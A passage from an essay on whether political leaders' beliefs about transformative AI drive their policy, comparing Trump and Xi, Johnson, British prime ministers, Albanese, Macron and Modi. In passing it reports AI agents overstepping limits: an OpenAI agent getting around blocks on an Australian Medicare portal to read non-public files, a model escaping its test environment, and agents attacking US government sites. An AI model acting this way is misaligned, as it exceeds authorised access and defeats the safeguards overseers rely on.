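- Budgets for any secret AGI project, or an order delaying a Chinese model because it was dangerous. Either would be better evidence than a speech.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, facing the same problem with very different sources of advice. Trump had heard executives contradict each other on the phone, while Xi's officials had probably settled most of their disagreements before anything reached him.

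AI was on the agenda by September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his Chinese counterparts discussed it during trade talks. Xi then spent three days in Washington. The summit closed without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). But both governments said in statements that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with talks due in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

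*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which matched almost word for word except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing an "AI Dialogue". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If Xi did agree, his government still didn't use the term in its statement. The difference is small, but it shows the risk of relying on one side's account of what the other leader accepted.

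Trump and Xi differed in public on AI risk. In September Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control. In November, in Shenzhen for a summit of Pacific economies, Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). When the two met there on 19 November, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

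Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. What came out of it is less clear:

| Reported result | Who reported it | How firm it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, the day after the meeting | An oral account by one side, and Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention it |
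| "Minimum guardrails" for AI safety | A financial news site | Vague, with no published text |
| A discussion of superintelligence | Trump | He said they didn't go into a definition, and he uses the word for all AI |
| Better coordination on safety risks | Xinhua | Xi's proposal, not a joint commitment |

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's announcement, which would be the most important of these if China confirmed it. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise about all military decisions would go much further but be much harder to check, because soldiers already use AI to choose what to look at and where to aim.

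It is also unclear whether officials held the promised dialogue as a separate meeting in November. Two days before Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Xi's and Trump's statements are weak evidence of how worried each man is about AI, because each said what suited his country's position. The United States has the best models and chips, so common rules would restrain it more than China. China is behind, so Xi gains by sounding responsible and asking the United States to be careful. He could have given the same speech even if he thought the danger was imaginary. Trump's words are slightly more informative, because he dismissed the danger even though most American voters wanted more regulation.

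The incentive account explains the agreement better than it explains the speeches. Both leaders accepted an incident channel although they disagreed in public about whether there was much to fear, presumably because neither wanted to mistake the other side's accident for an attack. So far neither has had to give anything up for the channel. That would change if a Chinese model escaped its test environment, as an OpenAI model did in July, and Xi had to choose between keeping the escape secret and telling Washington. Telling Washington would give a rival embarrassing information about Chinese AI, and it would be better evidence than any of his speeches that he fears losing control of AI.

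## Does belief lead to action?

Trump and Xi's incident channel shows that leaders can act together without sharing a belief. A leader can also accept a warning without acting on it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments take up some problems and ignore others. He relied largely on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s.

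### Kingdon's three conditions

According to Kingdon, a government is likely to act when three conditions hold at the same time:

- People in government recognise a problem. They put up with many bad conditions for years before deciding that they ought to do something. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible event such as a plane crash, can push a problem to the top of a leader's agenda.
- Somebody has a workable policy ready. Specialists usually develop proposals long before politicians want them.
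- The politics are favourable. This depends on the public mood, the balance of power in the legislature and which interest groups object.

Kingdon called such a moment a policy window and found that these windows soon close. He also found that a president has more influence than anyone else over which subjects the government discusses, but much less over which options it considers. A president who comes to believe that AI will transform the world can therefore meet the first condition almost alone. But the belief doesn't give her a workable policy, and it may not win any votes in the legislature. Ben Buchanan's account of Biden's White House fits this well, since officials expected AI to disrupt jobs but had no plan and no hope of help from Congress.

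Like the conviction account, the model can explain almost anything after the event. It is more useful for comparing two decisions by the same leader, as with Lyndon Johnson and air pollution.

### Johnson and carbon dioxide, 1965

In February 1965 Lyndon Johnson told Congress in a message on conservation that his generation had changed the atmosphere on a global scale, partly through "a steady increase in carbon dioxide from the burning of fossil fuels". That November his science advisers published a report on pollution, with an appendix on carbon dioxide by a group led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle. The report estimated that by 2000 the air would hold about 25% more carbon dioxide than in 1965, which could bring marked changes in climate. Johnson asked his departments to consider the report's recommendations, but he did nothing to limit carbon dioxide.

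Johnson also complained about car exhaust in the same message, and in October he signed a law that let the government limit it. Since he had raised both problems together, the other two conditions probably explain most of the difference. California had already written exhaust standards that Washington could copy, and people in Los Angeles could see the smog. The only remedy Revelle's group discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, at a cost of perhaps $500 million a year. It did not propose burning less coal or oil. No large group of voters was asking for the particle scheme, and the harm from carbon dioxide was decades away.

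One sentence in a long message is weak evidence that Johnson believed the warning or even noticed it. A speechwriter may have added the sentence because the science advisers were already working on the subject. But even if Johnson had fully believed the warning, the only policy he could have adopted in 1965 was more research.

### Sunak's year of AI safety

Rishi Sunak had a policy he could adopt quickly. In March 2023 his government published a plan for AI that ruled out new laws for the time being. In April it promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models. On 24 May he met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Two weeks later he announced a summit.

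In a speech that October, Sunak went further than most leaders had. He quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction that all three executives had signed and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The following week at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies also agreed to let governments test their models before release.

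The taskforce was set up before Sunak's meeting with the executives, so the sequence supports the industry account less strongly than it appears to. The executives may have made Sunak more worried, or given him the confidence to say in public what his advisers were already telling him. ChatGPT had made the subject prominent, specialists had proposed a testing body, and the companies did not object to one.

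Sunak lacked those advantages for passing a law. In the October speech he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The question was reasonable, but holding off on a law also spared him a fight with the companies. His response to a possible risk of extinction didn't force any company to change what it was doing. It cost about £100 million at first and came with a promise to maintain the institute's yearly funding until the end of the decade if it still needed the money.

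### What Sunak's successors kept

Sunak lost the July 2024 election to Keir Starmer, whose Labour Party had promised "binding regulation" of the few companies building the most powerful models. Within a month, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, saying that the Conservatives had never set aside the money. It revived the largest, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, the following year. Labour kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It kept postponing the bill to introduce the regulation it had promised. In June 2026 Starmer was still telling a technology conference that Britain was "on the precipice of something truly extraordinary" (Moore, 2026).

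Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the following months. In early December he appeared as prime minister with Hassabis and King Charles at an event described in *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (McElroy, 2026). Burnham sounds much more worried than Starmer did. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing "a dangerous tipping point", at which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes this view to the AI Security Institute, which had sent him a letter about the growing risks, and to the heads of AI laboratories. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Altman.

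Sunak had heard from the same three men before he gave his own warning. This time, however, the prime minister could also consult a government body, which now has more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Sunak's most lasting act may therefore have been to create a source of advice that does not depend on companies and that two later prime ministers inherited.

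Burnham has created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and plans to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. His government's budget added £500 million for testing advanced models, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. But the only bill named in the November announcement is about cyber security. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said at that autumn's Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

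Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train the necessary models there. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought this was overstated. Owners can sue a developer who copies their work without permission, which is different from a ban. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". *Guardrails for growth*, a November report from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), lists what British law still lacks. The government has no legal right to examine a model, companies have no general duty to report incidents, and nobody has a specific power to stop a dangerous system.

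### Orders, institutions, budgets and laws

Joe Biden chose to act on AI through an executive order rather than a law. The order, which he signed on 30 October 2023, gave federal agencies about 150 tasks and required companies to report on their largest models. Because it didn't need a vote in Congress, Donald Trump could revoke it on his own, and he did so on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

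The American and British cases suggest a rough ranking of how well a leader's acts survive:

| Kind of act | Example | What a successor has to do to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Biden's AI order, 2023 | Sign another order | Trump revoked it at once |
| Budget | Conservative plans for £1.3 billion of computing | Leave the money out | Labour shelved the plans, then revived the largest |
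| Institution | The British and American AI safety institutes | Close it and lose its staff | Both survive under new names |
| Law | The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories | Win a vote in the legislature | Trump asked Congress to repeal it, and Congress did not |

Budgets are the hardest to classify as reversible or irreversible, because a successor can easily cancel promised spending but can't recover money already spent. Institutions survive partly because new leaders find uses for them. Trump's officials had little interest in Biden's idea of AI safety, but they kept his testing centre and used it to compare American models with Chinese ones. When Mythos alarmed them in 2026, they already had people who could test it.

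A law lasts longest, but a successor can still change how it works, as Trump did when he turned some of the money promised to the chipmaker Intel into a government shareholding. Laws are also much harder to make. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees in the House of Representatives passed 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the whole House by mid-September. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposals that were more ambitious and would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. A president who thinks transformative AI may arrive within his term could reasonably prefer an order that works now to a law that may never pass, even knowing that his successor can undo the order.

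### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending got around blocks on an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent read files that were not public, though investigators found no sign that it had seen anyone's medical records.

A warning about a breach of the government's own computers moved slowly through the official channel, even though the breach had already happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not hear about it for three months. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't notice the message for a day and a half. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026),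 which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He told reporters that he had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman and that both the delay and the email were unacceptable (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He also set up a taskforce. On 10 November his government announced a plan for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks or were slow to report incidents. It also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One was to consider making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

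Albanese had changed direction on AI before he knew of OpenAI's breach, so Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) is only partly right to present the regulator as a response to it. In April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still said that its approach would keep building on existing laws. In a speech on 15 July, Albanese promised mandatory national standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in his own department. Parliament appointed a committee on AI on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

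But the July standards were mainly about data centres, their energy and water use, and payment for Australian writers and artists. In that speech, published as *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) said it was not his goal to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk". In May his assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, had said the government did not want a single AI regulator because the technology would be part of the whole economy, according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). Six months later the government wanted a dedicated regulator for the safety of the models themselves. The breach seems to have changed what the planned law would cover more than whether there would be one.

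All three of Kingdon's conditions held. The breach was a focusing event involving one of the country's most valued institutions, which Albanese had praised at the start of his July speech on AI. The Office of AI was already designing a law that officials could add safety rules to. Charlton had also warned in a speech about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, so the idea was not new to the government. Voters were uneasy too. In a June poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 64% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits (Pearlman 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*).

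The breach probably didn't change Albanese's belief that AI would be transformative. He had said in July that AI's effect on the economy was no longer a question of "if" or "when", and an agent getting around a website's defences is poor evidence about jobs or growth. He was plainly angry with OpenAI, but a changed view of one company doesn't explain announcing a regulator for all of them. He more likely came to see uncontrolled AI as a problem for his own government and not only for experts. This is a guess from his public acts, and he may simply have seen that voters expected a response. He called the direct effects of the breach "minor" when he announced the regulator.

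His plans are also still plans. The government expects to legislate in 2027, and Kingdon's windows can close in less time than that.

### Macron and Modi at their summits

Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi described AI as a historic change, then mostly invited companies to invest in it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, which they co-chaired, Modi said that AI was "writing the code for humanity in this century". Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, nearly all of it from private and foreign investors, and offered them France's plentiful nuclear electricity. France had just set up an institute to evaluate AI, but the institute coordinates existing bodies and has no power to stop a model.

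France has binding AI rules because the EU's AI Act applies there, but the act is a poor guide to Macron's beliefs. He worked to soften it in 2023, and in November 2025 his government and Germany's asked for a year's delay to its rules on high-risk uses.

Modi hosted the summit in Delhi a year later and called for AI that put people first, stayed accountable and reached the poor. In 2024 his government had approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its national AI programme, mostly for computing power, Indian models and startups. Its February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they served customers from data centres in India. Its AI guidelines, published in November 2025, relied on existing laws. The main new rule that took effect around the summit required labels on AI-made images and videos.

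Both leaders' spending is consistent with their speeches, since someone who expects AI to transform the world may well want as much of the investment as possible. But neither had to give up much. Albanese has been more willing to give something up. He refused to let AI companies train on Australian work without permission and wants them to supply their own power, although economists estimate that the data-centre boom will be worth A$150 billion by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Those choices show how much he cares about artists and electricity prices, but they are little evidence of whether he expects transformative AI.

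### Could incentives explain all of this?

Supporters of the incentive account can offer a plausible motive in every case without mentioning belief. The natural reply is to find a leader who faced similar pressures and chose differently:

| Leader | What he stood to gain | Who chose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Very little from limiting carbon dioxide, since the harm would come long after he left office | No other leader in 1965 |
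| Sunak | A world role for Britain after it left the EU, and an achievement before a difficult election | Macron, who turned his own summit towards investment |
| Biden | A response to public worry that did not need Congress | Trump, who revoked it despite the same rivalry with China |
| Albanese | The approval of worried voters, at the expense of foreign companies | Trump, who accepted self-policing after OpenAI agents had also attacked American government sites |
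| Macron and Modi | Investment, and a chance for their own countries' AI companies | Sunak, who made safety the subject of his summit |

Some of these comparisons are closer than others. Albanese and Trump both had anxious voters, but OpenAI brings jobs and tax revenue to the United States, so Trump had more to lose by restricting it. Biden and Trump led the same country but answered to different parties and donors. Sunak and Macron are a closer match because both led medium-sized economies and wanted to attract AI companies. But their summits were fifteen months apart, and the alarm that followed ChatGPT had faded by the second. Sunak's choice of subject for his summit is hard to explain without some belief that the danger was real. He later took paid advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, and said he would give the money to charity. Those roles show he was on good terms with the industry,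 but they can't show why he acted in 2023.

The incentive account best explains decisions about binding laws. Three British prime ministers from two parties have now heard warnings about advanced AI, paid for an institute to study it and declined to regulate AI companies through an AI-specific law. Their public statements ranged from Starmer's optimism to Burnham's talk of a tipping point, which suggests that their beliefs differed, but all three wanted investment from those companies and good relations with Washington.

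Albanese has the same reasons to avoid a law, and the Trump administration is already angry about Australia's rules for social media. Henry Fraser, a technology lawyer at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the Australians either did not expect an American backlash or had decided that local politics favoured acting anyway. Fraser's explanation is about incentives. To distinguish Albanese's beliefs from electoral advantage, outsiders would need to see whether he keeps the safety rules in his 2027 bill if voters lose interest and Washington threatens to retaliate.
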